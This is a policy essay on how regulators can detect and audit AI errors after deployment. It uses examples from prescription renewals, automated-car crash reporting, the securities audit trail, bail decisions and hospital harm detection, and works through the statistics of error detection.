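Suppose an AI service renews 20,000 metformin prescriptions in a year, and a state wants to know how often the patient's latest kidney test should have ruled the drug out. The figures in this example are invented.

The state could ask for a sample of the company's logs with the identities removed, as Utah does. HIPAA's standard method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and any date more exact than the year. An analyst can work around the missing dates by recording intervals, such as "test 40 days before renewal". The missing names are a much bigger problem because the kidney test is in the hospital's records, and nobody can look it up without a name. Reviewers could therefore read all 20,000 logs without finding any errors of this kind.

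The state would do better to have the records reviewed at the hospitals. It would draw 600 renewals at random and send the names to the five hospital systems that treat these patients. A clinician at each hospital would open the record, find the last kidney test before the renewal, and report only "safe", "unsafe" or "no test on file" to the state. HIPAA already allows a similar arrangement for researchers planning a study, who may read records at the hospital but not take them away.

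If each check takes 15 minutes, the audit takes 150 hours and costs $22,500 at $150 an hour. Legal agreements with the five hospital systems might add $10,000 each, bringing the total to $72,500. That is about $3.60 for each of 20,000 renewals, nearly as much as the $4 Doctronic charges. In later years, with the agreements in place, the cost would fall to a little over $1 per renewal.

If the clinicians found six unsafe renewals, or 1% of the sample, that would suggest about 200 in the whole year. Publishing the count of six raises another privacy problem. Health agencies often withhold any count between 1 and 10, because a very small number can identify someone in a small town. A state that followed this practice could announce only that between 1 and 10 of the 600 renewals were unsafe. The public would know only that the AI had endangered somewhere between about 30 and just over 300 people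 that year.

The state would still know the exact figure and could act on it, as long as the hospitals had not already withheld their own small counts. If all five reported "fewer than 11", nobody could calculate the exact total. An agency should therefore wait until just before publication to withhold any small counts.

The audit would also miss people with no test on file. Some of them have no regular doctor, and they are among those most likely to use a $4 service. The state could offer them a free blood test, which would cost more but help both them and the auditors.

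Europe plans to make this kind of work routine. From 2029, its Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, will let approved applicants test algorithms on health records. They will work inside secure systems and take away only anonymous results.

### When nobody keeps the log

Privacy makes an audit like this slower and more expensive, but auditors can still do it as long as the records exist. The strongest argument that privacy prevents oversight is that companies and hospitals may delete AI logs to protect patients.

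Under an arrangement called zero data retention, an AI company answers a request and keeps no copy of the question or the answer. Hospitals have good reason to want this, because thieves can't steal records the company hasn't kept. In 2020, a blackmailer used therapy notes stolen from the Finnish company Vastaamo to threaten individual patients. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, exposed data on about 190 million people.

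This loss is clearest with AI scribes, which listen to a doctor's appointment and write the note. Many hospitals delete the audio soon afterward. Suppose a patient mentions chest pain, the scribe writes that she had none, and the doctor, who is running late, signs the note. The note may stay in her record for decades, but the recording, which was the only evidence that could prove it wrong, has been deleted.

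Courts can't obtain records that nobody kept. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the order lapsed that September. The order never covered business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their conversations to preserve. The court later balanced privacy against the need for evidence by requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with the identities removed, but it could do this only for users whose data the company still held.

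HIPAA does not require any of this deletion. Nor does it set how long hospitals must keep medical records, which is mostly up to state law. An AI log that no state counts as part of the medical record may have no minimum retention period. A legislature could change that by treating the log as part of the record. The AI company could still keep nothing, since the hospital would hold the only copy under the same protection as the patient's other notes.

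This would settle most of the conflict inside hospitals, but they would have one more sensitive file to guard. The AI company still could not see patterns across hospitals. If an AI scribe drops chest pain from one note in each of 200 hospitals, nobody would see more than one of the mistakes. Hospitals would need to report such errors to a common body, without patients' names, much as pilots report safety problems to NASA.

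When someone uses a consumer chatbot, no hospital keeps a copy of the conversation, so the user may have the only copy outside the company. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, relied on months of ChatGPT conversations they had found on his phone when they sued OpenAI. ChatGPT's temporary mode leaves no history on the phone, and OpenAI normally deletes those chats within 30 days.

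## Whether records can be required after deployment starts

A legislature could order chatbot companies to keep such conversations for longer, but the rule would come years after people began to confide in chatbots. Under the records-first argument, it should have come first. Two industries offer a test of that argument, because both automated first and added much of their record-keeping later. Self-driving cars used public roads for over a decade before the US government made companies report their crashes. Computers handled most US share trading before regulators had an easy way to follow an order from one exchange to another.

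### Crash reports for automated cars

Google began testing self-driving cars on California roads in 2009, and Tesla released its Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2015. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, relied largely on voluntary reports from developers. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, and the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Investigators could work this out because Uber's engineers had built the car to log data, which no federal rule required.

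NHTSA made crash reports compulsory in June 2021 with its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The order went to 108 carmakers, software firms and other companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). It applies to automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and to "level 2" systems such as Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it (NHTSA, 2021), so a company can't avoid a report because its software switched off just before the impact.

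Companies at first had to report a serious crash within one calendar day of learning about it and send an update on the tenth day, as Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) explains. Serious crashes included those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies had to report minor crashes of automated driving systems monthly.

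NHTSA has since relaxed the deadlines. In May 2023, it gave companies five days to report less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). A third amendment, in June 2025, extended the five-day deadline to the most serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones. NHTSA says it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and concentrate on safety-critical information.

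The reports have errors and gaps. Some companies classified automated driving systems as level 2 systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data. The order also doesn't require companies to say how many miles their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A robotaxi company watches its fleet closely and will learn of almost any crash, but a company that sells cars to the public may not. NHTSA found in 2024 that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

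California acted earlier than the federal government and required more. Since 2014, companies have needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test automated cars on public roads, and the state later added permits for testing without a driver and for public use. In 2023, permit holders had to report any collision within ten days, and those testing cars also had to report their mileage and how often the automation disengaged. The DMV could suspend a permit immediately if it judged the cars unsafe. NHTSA can investigate, fine companies and order recalls, but companies don't need its permission to put cars that meet federal standards on the road.

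### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

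Cruise had video of all this, and many of its employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting regulators. Its representatives planned to play the video without describing the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing the footage clearly and in full. Nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

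The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the complete video and received it on October 13. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video at the first meeting. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of its safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. It then recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned.

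Cruise later paid fines of $112,500 to the state commission that licenses passenger services, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, was small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

The car's own record was excellent, so a better recorder would not have helped. The problem was that regulators depended on Cruise to tell them what the record contained. The reporting order still helped in one way, by requiring Cruise to give a written account that prosecutors could later compare with the video. The permit mattered more, because the DMV could take the cars off California's streets without waiting for a prosecution or proving a defect.

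### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has published the most detailed evidence that an automated car can be safer than a human driver. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin), using the 56.7 million miles the cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, with similar results.

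Waymo employees wrote the study, and they had to make choices about the comparison, such as adjusting for the many minor crashes between human drivers that are never reported to the police. But the crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file under the federal order, so outsiders can repeat much of the analysis, although they still have to trust Waymo for the mileage.

Insurance claims provide a partial check, since the people who file them have no reason to favor Waymo. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have. This is good evidence about injuries, but proving a lower death rate takes far more driving.

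Crash reports also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times. The federal order didn't require Waymo to report these incidents, because none involved a crash. The district knew about them because its buses had cameras. Waymo issued a recall in December to correct the software.

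### Five months to reconstruct one afternoon

Financial markets had many more records than the car industry when they automated, but nobody could combine them. In the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indexes fell about 5% in five minutes and then recovered. More than 300 shares and funds lost over 60% of their value. Some that had been worth $30 or more sold for a penny, according to *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule that the main US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in response to such problems.

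Prices were already unsteady that day when one firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to other markets within minutes (Chilton, 2010, in *Crash Cart*). Regulators wanted to know whether buyers had disappeared before prices collapsed or in response to the collapse. To find out, they needed the order books, which list the outstanding offers to buy and sell each share at each moment.

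No regulator had all the records. One audit trail, begun in 1996, covered orders that passed through brokers but left out activity on the exchanges. Another system identified the customer behind a trade and recorded the date but not the time. When SEC staff combined the sources, they couldn't remove duplicate orders or put events from different markets in the right sequence. They eventually assembled more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges, which took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of that day's activity.

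The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had a much easier job. The contracts at the center of the crash traded on a single exchange, and the agency had analyzed their full order book by early July. The two agencies published their joint findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. But even the full order book didn't reveal everything. The joint report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders for the same contracts that day, intending to cancel them. US authorities did not charge him until 2015.

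### Fourteen years to build the trail

On May 26, 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of every order in US shares and options. The SEC must have started on the plan before the crash, but the crash became one of its best arguments for it. The database would track each order from the customer to the exchange, through every change, until it was filled or canceled.

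The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, 12 years after the rule and 14 years after the flash crash.

One reason for the delay was that the SEC told competing exchanges to design and run the system together. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019. The computer-generated records were also harder to combine than one might expect. Under the older audit trail, brokers' reports failed automatic checks almost 425,000 times a day, and surveillance across firms typically began five business days after the reports arrived. The SEC first wanted data in real time, but settled for reports by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

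The system also had to handle far more trading than planned. The 2016 plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

The trail records only what happened to each order. If an AI decides to sell, the trail will show when and at what price, but not which information the AI used. An investigator would have to get that from the firm.

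### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some errors happen too fast for any record to help, as the trading firm Knight Capital found two weeks after the SEC adopted the audit trail rule. On August 1, 2012, Knight began using new software meant for eight servers, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of them. Orders reaching that server set off an obsolete function, which kept sending new orders because it didn't register when earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million and survived only because other firms put in money.

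The SEC had required brokers since 2011 to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a set financial limit. In 2013 it fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under that rule. Knight had no check that compared orders with what customers had asked for just before the orders left its system. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Knight also had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

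Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. The firm had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

An audit trail that receives its data the next morning could have explained Knight's loss but not reduced it. When software can do serious damage in minutes, requiring better logs, whether before or after deployment, doesn't let a government do without automatic limits.

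### The fight over investors' names

The audit trail is now in the kind of privacy dispute people usually associate with medicine. The SEC originally wanted it to identify every customer. In 2012, the SEC argued that without a consistent identifier for each customer, no analysis could detect fraud carried out through orders at several brokers.

Opponents argue that the government shouldn't collect data on millions of investors whom it doesn't suspect of anything, and that hackers would target the database. The head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, has called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A leak of SEC case files in July strengthened the security argument (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls*), although the files were not part of the trail.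 The House Financial Services Committee (2026) had raised similar concerns in February. A lawsuit challenging the whole system, *Davidson v. Atkins*, was still pending in July, according to an opinion piece by a group that supports the suit (Washington Examiner, 2026, *The SEC’s CAT has hidden in alleys long enough*).

The SEC has backed down from requiring some personal data. It let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers and dates of birth in 2020, and the names and addresses of American investors in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they already held. The trail still uses a code for each customer, so regulators can see when one person places orders through two brokers. To learn who that person is, they have to ask the brokers, who have ten business days to answer.

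This resembles the audit of prescription renewals in which hospitals keep the names and the state sees only results. It is a reasonable compromise for most investigations, but a name that arrives after ten days may come too late to freeze a fraudster's profits. In 2012 the SEC warned that some fraudsters move the money abroad as soon as their trades settle, which then took three days.

Who should pay is also disputed. SIFMA, the brokers' lobby, objected in *Government in the Dark* (2024) that exchanges and brokers paid all the costs of a system that mainly benefits the SEC. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement in 2025. The SEC approved a new one in March 2026 in *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), and opponents went back to court within days.

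On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the trail and pay for it with money from Congress. The 29 exchanges and associations that now run it would still report much the same data, as would brokers. Firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, which addresses the sequencing problem of 2010. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

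### Why cars were quicker

| | Automated cars | Share trading |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before usable records | Road tests from 2009, California permits from 2014, national crash reports from 2021 | Partial trails from 1996, a complete one in 2024 |
| Known harm in the interval | Deaths, including Elaine Herzberg's | Flash crash losses, and an unknown amount of undetected fraud |
| Who pays for the system | Companies pay to report, taxpayers pay for the regulators | Exchanges and brokers, or taxpayers under the 2026 proposal |

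A government that requires records only after deployment starts can't easily measure the harm done before then. Nobody can count how many crashes involved driver-assistance systems before 2021, for example, because most companies had no duty to report them. Those harmed may include people who never agreed to take part in the experiment, such as Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber test car in 2018.

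The premise that record-keeping takes years to build fits finance much better than it fits cars. NHTSA's order took effect within days of its publication, and within a few months the agency had reports from across the country. Machines produced data automatically in both industries, so automation alone can't explain the difference. But a crash report makes sense by itself, while a record of one trading order is of little use until someone links it to other firms' records. Only a handful of companies ran driverless cars in California in 2023, and a regulator could question each one in person, whereas the audit trail had to collect compatible data from every US stock and options exchange and thousands of brokers.

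The DMV's power to withdraw Cruise's permit didn't make the company honest, but it let the DMV penalize Cruise severely once it discovered the dishonesty. Regulators can suspend brokers too, though they would hesitate to shut down a major exchange for being slow to build a database. The threat of withdrawing a permit is credible only while the public can do without the company. This is a reason to require records early in deployment, even if they weren't required before it started.

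Utah's prescription pilots meet these conditions fairly well. The software can log each decision, only a few companies take part, and the state can end their agreements. Courts don't meet them, because thousands of judges choose their own tools and nobody issues them a permit to use AI. However, a harmful prescription renewal is much easier to overlook than an accident like the one in California, where a woman was trapped under a car.

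## How many cases it takes to find an error

A regulator won't correct an AI system's error until someone notices it, so an error that is easy to overlook will harm more people before anyone acts. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be and why better records sometimes do little to reduce it.

### From an error to a correction

An organization can capture, keep and review the record of an error without anyone recognizing the error or confirming it. The detection rate, d, is the product of the chances at all five steps:

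d = capture × retention × review × recognition × confirmation

Each term is the chance that an error passes that step, given that it has passed the ones before.

Suppose an AI gets a share e of its decisions wrong, a share d of those errors is detected and confirmed, and a regulator orders a fix after k confirmed errors. On average, the AI will by then have made about k/d errors in k/(e × d) decisions. As an illustration, suppose the AI errs once in 1,000 decisions and the regulator acts after five confirmed errors. If half the errors are confirmed, the AI will have made an average of about 10 errors in 10,000 decisions before the fix is ordered. If 2% are confirmed, the average rises to about 250 errors in 250,000 decisions, and the number of errors would fall outside the range from 140 to 360 about a third of the time.

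The AI also keeps making errors until the harm appears and the developer releases a fix. Say it makes 1,000 decisions a day, and therefore one error a day. If the harm takes 60 days to appear, as in the metformin case, and the fix takes another 30, that adds 90 errors, bringing the totals to 100 and 340. Where detection is good, most of the harm comes from this delay, so a faster fix would help more than a better search.

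When detection is poor, it matters which step is weak. A detection rate of 0.02 could arise if capture, retention and review each worked 95% of the time, but reviewers recognized only 4% of the errors that reached them and investigators confirmed 60% of those. About 240 errors would then have to occur for five to be confirmed. Doubling the reviewers' success to 8% would reduce that number to about 120, while perfect capture, retention and review would reduce it only to about 210, so an organization could spend heavily on its logs and gain very little.

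The number of cases it takes to find an error, k, is partly a choice. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes but left the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport in place despite more than 15,000 close approaches in the data.

### A detection rate from real hospitals

Few organizations know what share of their errors they detect, because they would need a separate count that includes the errors they missed. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has made such a count of harm in ordinary hospital care, but not of AI errors. Its reviewers looked for harm among 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals what they had recorded and done about it.

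The hospitals' answers covered 266 harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems captured 94 of these and missed about half, while the rest were unclear. Enough follow-up information was available for 48 of the captured events. The hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11. If those 48 were typical of captured events, about 8% of all the harm events led to an improvement, or 12% if the hospitals had captured every unclear one.

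Staff left 46% of the missed events unrecorded because they didn't consider them harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm. An AI system can log a decision without anyone recognizing that it was harmful, but a reviewer still has to recognize the harm later.

Detection can improve. In a 2012 report, the inspector general had found that hospitals missed 86% of such events, TechTarget notes. But even obvious harm can go unreported. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injuries and hospitalization among their Medicare residents, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

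A smaller organization could estimate how many errors it misses by giving the same cases to two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 of those errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%, so the 20 errors the second reviewer found are probably about 40% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 50. Together they found 38, so they probably missed about 12. The estimate leaves out errors that no reviewer could see from the file, such as those that depend on a missing test.

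### What a spotless record proves

When one error can kill everyone on an airliner, a regulator can't wait for five errors to occur. It will want evidence beforehand, and a long run without a failure is a natural kind.

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge a run of cases without a failure. If a system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance drops to 5% once n × p reaches about 3. So after n cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

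If the physicians reviewing the AI's decisions for Utah's first 250 patients found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. If the AI made one dangerous error in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that even perfect reviewers would find none in the first 250.

The rule also assumes that people notice every error. If they detect only a share d of errors, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). After 250,000 decisions without a confirmed error, a sector that detects every error can be confident that its AI errs less than once in 83,000 decisions, while a sector that detects 2% of errors can be confident only that its AI errs less than about once in 1,700. A government that ignored detection rates would tend to trust AI most in the sectors where people are worst at finding its mistakes.

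Demonstrating that aviation meets its target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without such a failure. US passenger airlines would need roughly 240 years to fly that many hours at their pace since 2009.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, makes the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

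A real fleet will eventually kill someone, and a test that allows for deaths takes many more miles. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and involve about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would show that self-driving cars at least match the human rate. Larger improvements also take fewer miles to prove, so Waymo could show a large reduction in serious injuries long before it could show one in deaths. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives, but expected some uncertainty to remain even with these measures.

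### What a jailed defendant would have done

This arithmetic works only if we can learn the right answer. For some decisions, we can learn it only if the decision goes one way. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether the person comes back, and the police may learn of a new crime. When the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns what the person would have done, and no record-keeping rule can solve this because the event never happened. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this difficulty its usual name, and *Triage Score* (2026) still calls it a central challenge in evaluating such decisions.

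*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) shows how misleading a complete record can be. In its dataset of 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases, only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. An AI trained on these records unadjusted would learn that defendants like those in jail nearly always come to court.

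They tried five ways of dealing with the jailed defendants. One assumed that all of them would have appeared in court if released, and another that none would have. Others left these defendants out or guessed their behavior from that of similar defendants who were released. Each method rests on an assumption nobody can check, and the choice of method sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of AI model did.

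The gap also biases any attempt to correct an AI. Suppose a system wrongly recommends release 100 times and jail 100 times, and judges always follow it. If investigators detect half of the wrongful releases, they will find 50 errors, but none of the defendants who were jailed and could safely have gone home. A regulator that fixes only the errors it can see will make the system stricter after every review.

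Lending has the same bias. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made small loans. The company knew which borrowers had defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it saw the errors that lost it money and missed those that mostly hurt applicants.

### Getting around the missing outcomes

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants, and one releases 900 while the other releases 800. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 900, let an algorithm choose the 100 riskiest to jail, and see how the remaining 800 behaved. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 800, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The comparison needs no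 guesses about how people would have behaved, because everyone in it was released. But it can't show whether the 100 people the lenient judge jailed should have been released.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this idea to New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 42% without more misconduct. These estimates rely on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courthouse News reports in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* that the economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed 758,027 New York decisions and concluded that at least 32% of the city's judges made decisions that didn't fit a standard model of weighing risks. Such studies can find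 a pattern of mistakes without being able to identify which defendants were harmed.

A court can also run an experiment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials saw a risk score in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A simple formula calculated the score from age, charges and criminal history. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that officials moved somewhat toward the formula's recommendations, but new crime was about the same in both groups, at 28% with the score and 27% without. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't change significantly either. The researchers suspect that the score predicted poorly and that bail affected the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested.

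Randomization helps with the missing outcomes because both groups contain about the same number of people who would commit a crime if released. Suppose that in 1,000 hearings without advice, judges release 700 people and 140 of them commit a crime. In 1,000 hearings with advice, they release 650 and 130 commit a crime. The advice has led judges to hold 50 more people. Ten of them would have committed a crime, since ten fewer of those released did, so the other 40 didn't need to be held. We therefore know how many more people were held unnecessarily with advice than without it, even though we don't know the total for either group.

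This is the main idea of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to 1,891 early cases from the Dane County trial. The advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judges' decisions. Following the formula alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, and a language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges. That model is at least two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The method is more useful than the finding because a court can repeat it with any system while a judge still makes every decision.

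The Dane County researchers did not report until January 2024, more than six years after the first hearings. A court that waited that long would be evaluating an AI that nobody used anymore. A larger court would collect cases faster. New York City had 251,917 arraignments with a pretrial release decision from 2021 to 2023, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*. The city's assessment tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of them, so if judges had always followed it, the city could have seen most of the outcomes.

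Ordinary checks are much weaker. San Francisco, which uses the same kind of score as Dane County, produced 8,134 scores in 2025, and a review covered about 22 of them (0.27%). Superior Court of California (2026) pointed out that this left a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points and that such a review would normally aim for 300 to 400 cases.

### Cancer scans and airstrikes

Missing outcomes are less of a problem in breast screening, because a cancer that radiologists miss is often found later, as in the Swedish mammography trial. If radiologists call a woman back, further tests usually show whether she has cancer.

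Mistakes in airstrikes are among the hardest to find. Nobody learns what the people in a bombed house would have done, and the military may never learn who they were, because investigators rarely visit the site. Analysts can find some mistakes on video, and relatives and monitoring groups report others, but the military often can't or doesn't confirm these reports. As with bail, the known errors are a biased sample, because an enemy whom the AI overlooked may attack later and reveal the error, while a civilian killed by mistake may remain in the files as an enemy.

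The table compares these uses with others from earlier sections. The volumes measure different things, so they show only how quickly cases accumulate within each row.

| Use of AI | Volume | Delay before ground truth | Who can recognize an error | Is a randomized trial possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping aircraft apart | Over 12 million US airline flight hours a year | Minutes | Pilots, controllers, anyone with the radar data | In simulators |
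| Share trading | 154 trillion audit records in 2024 | Minutes for runaway orders, years for some fraud | The firm, the exchange, regulators | Yes, with small orders |
| Driverless cars | 127 million Waymo miles by September 2025 | Usually immediate for a crash | People at the scene, the company | Difficult, so researchers compare with human drivers |
| Bail | About 84,000 decisions a year in New York City | Months after a release, never after jailing | Courts and police, but only for releases | Yes, by randomizing the advice |
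| Small-claims rulings | Many small cases across thousands of judges | Often never | The losing party, sometimes | Yes, but often without a way to tell which rulings were right |
| Airstrikes | Over 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran | Days, years or never | Analysts, witnesses, relatives | Only in exercises |
| Breast screening | 105,934 women in the Swedish trial | Up to about two years | Doctors who later diagnose a cancer | Yes, and Sweden has run one |
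| Prescription renewals | 2,317 requests in nine months in Utah | Weeks or months | A clinician with the patient's test results | Yes, but Utah's pilot has no comparison group |

Bail and airstrike decisions both come from sectors that keep extensive records, but their most serious errors are among the hardest to recognize. For example, nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Errors in prescription renewals are also hard to find at present because kidney tests are missing, but that is easier to fix, since a state could pay someone to look them up.

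## Who decides the order, and whether lessons carry over

A state can require kidney tests in a prescribing pilot because it can end the company's contract. Nobody has similar power over every sector. Several groups can each speed up or delay AI in part of the economy, and their separate choices have produced an order that nobody planned.

### Who can hold a sector back

Legislatures have the broadest power to set the order, but they have mostly regulated one use at a time, as when Illinois banned AI therapy. None seems to have ranked sectors by how well each could find an AI's errors.

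Regulators can stop products only in their own fields. The FAA, for example, can't stop a court from adopting AI too soon. Within aviation, Corrigan and colleagues found that the FAA's existing powers generally let it govern AI on aircraft and in air traffic control, though it needed to update its rules on software assurance, staff training, pilot licensing and cybersecurity.

Government buyers can set conditions for AI across many fields. In March 2024 the White House budget office gave civilian agencies until December to test and begin monitoring any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The agencies' inventories listed more than 2,100 uses of AI. About 350 of them affected rights or safety, and more than half of those got extra time to comply. A 2025 memo replaced the rule with similar duties and a new one-year deadline. Neither version covered national security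 systems, where the government was moving fastest.

Insurers can hold back a private company by refusing to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. But Doctronic says it obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI, which made Utah's pilot easier to start. Insurers have far less influence over the state, because the US government mostly bears its own losses and people generally can't sue judges for damages over their rulings. Anyone who wants the state's coercive powers to be the last place AI is used therefore can't count on insurers to delay it there.

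### Which sectors went first

No survey seems to compare sectors by their use of AI for high-stakes decisions, but surveys within sectors give a rough picture. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of the UK financial firms they surveyed used AI. The firms considered only 16% of their uses highly important to the business, and in 2% of uses the AI made decisions with no human involvement. Almost half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it.

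In a federal survey, 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI connected to their health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that, of the hospitals using such models in 2023, 61% had tested their accuracy on local patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to do local tests.

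In a 2025 survey of US state courts by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 17% of respondents said their court used generative AI, but most of the federal judges in the Northwestern study had used AI themselves. The surveys covered different courts and asked different questions, but the results are consistent with individual judges adopting tools before their institutions do.

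Audit regimes explain little about which sectors adopt AI. Medicine adopted predictive AI widely, despite the claim that privacy law forces it to wait, and many hospitals did so without checking it. In British finance, insurers had the highest share of firms using AI, at 95%. Exchanges and similar market operators had the lowest, at 57%, even though their business depends on detailed transaction records. There were few firms in that group, so the gap may partly be chance.

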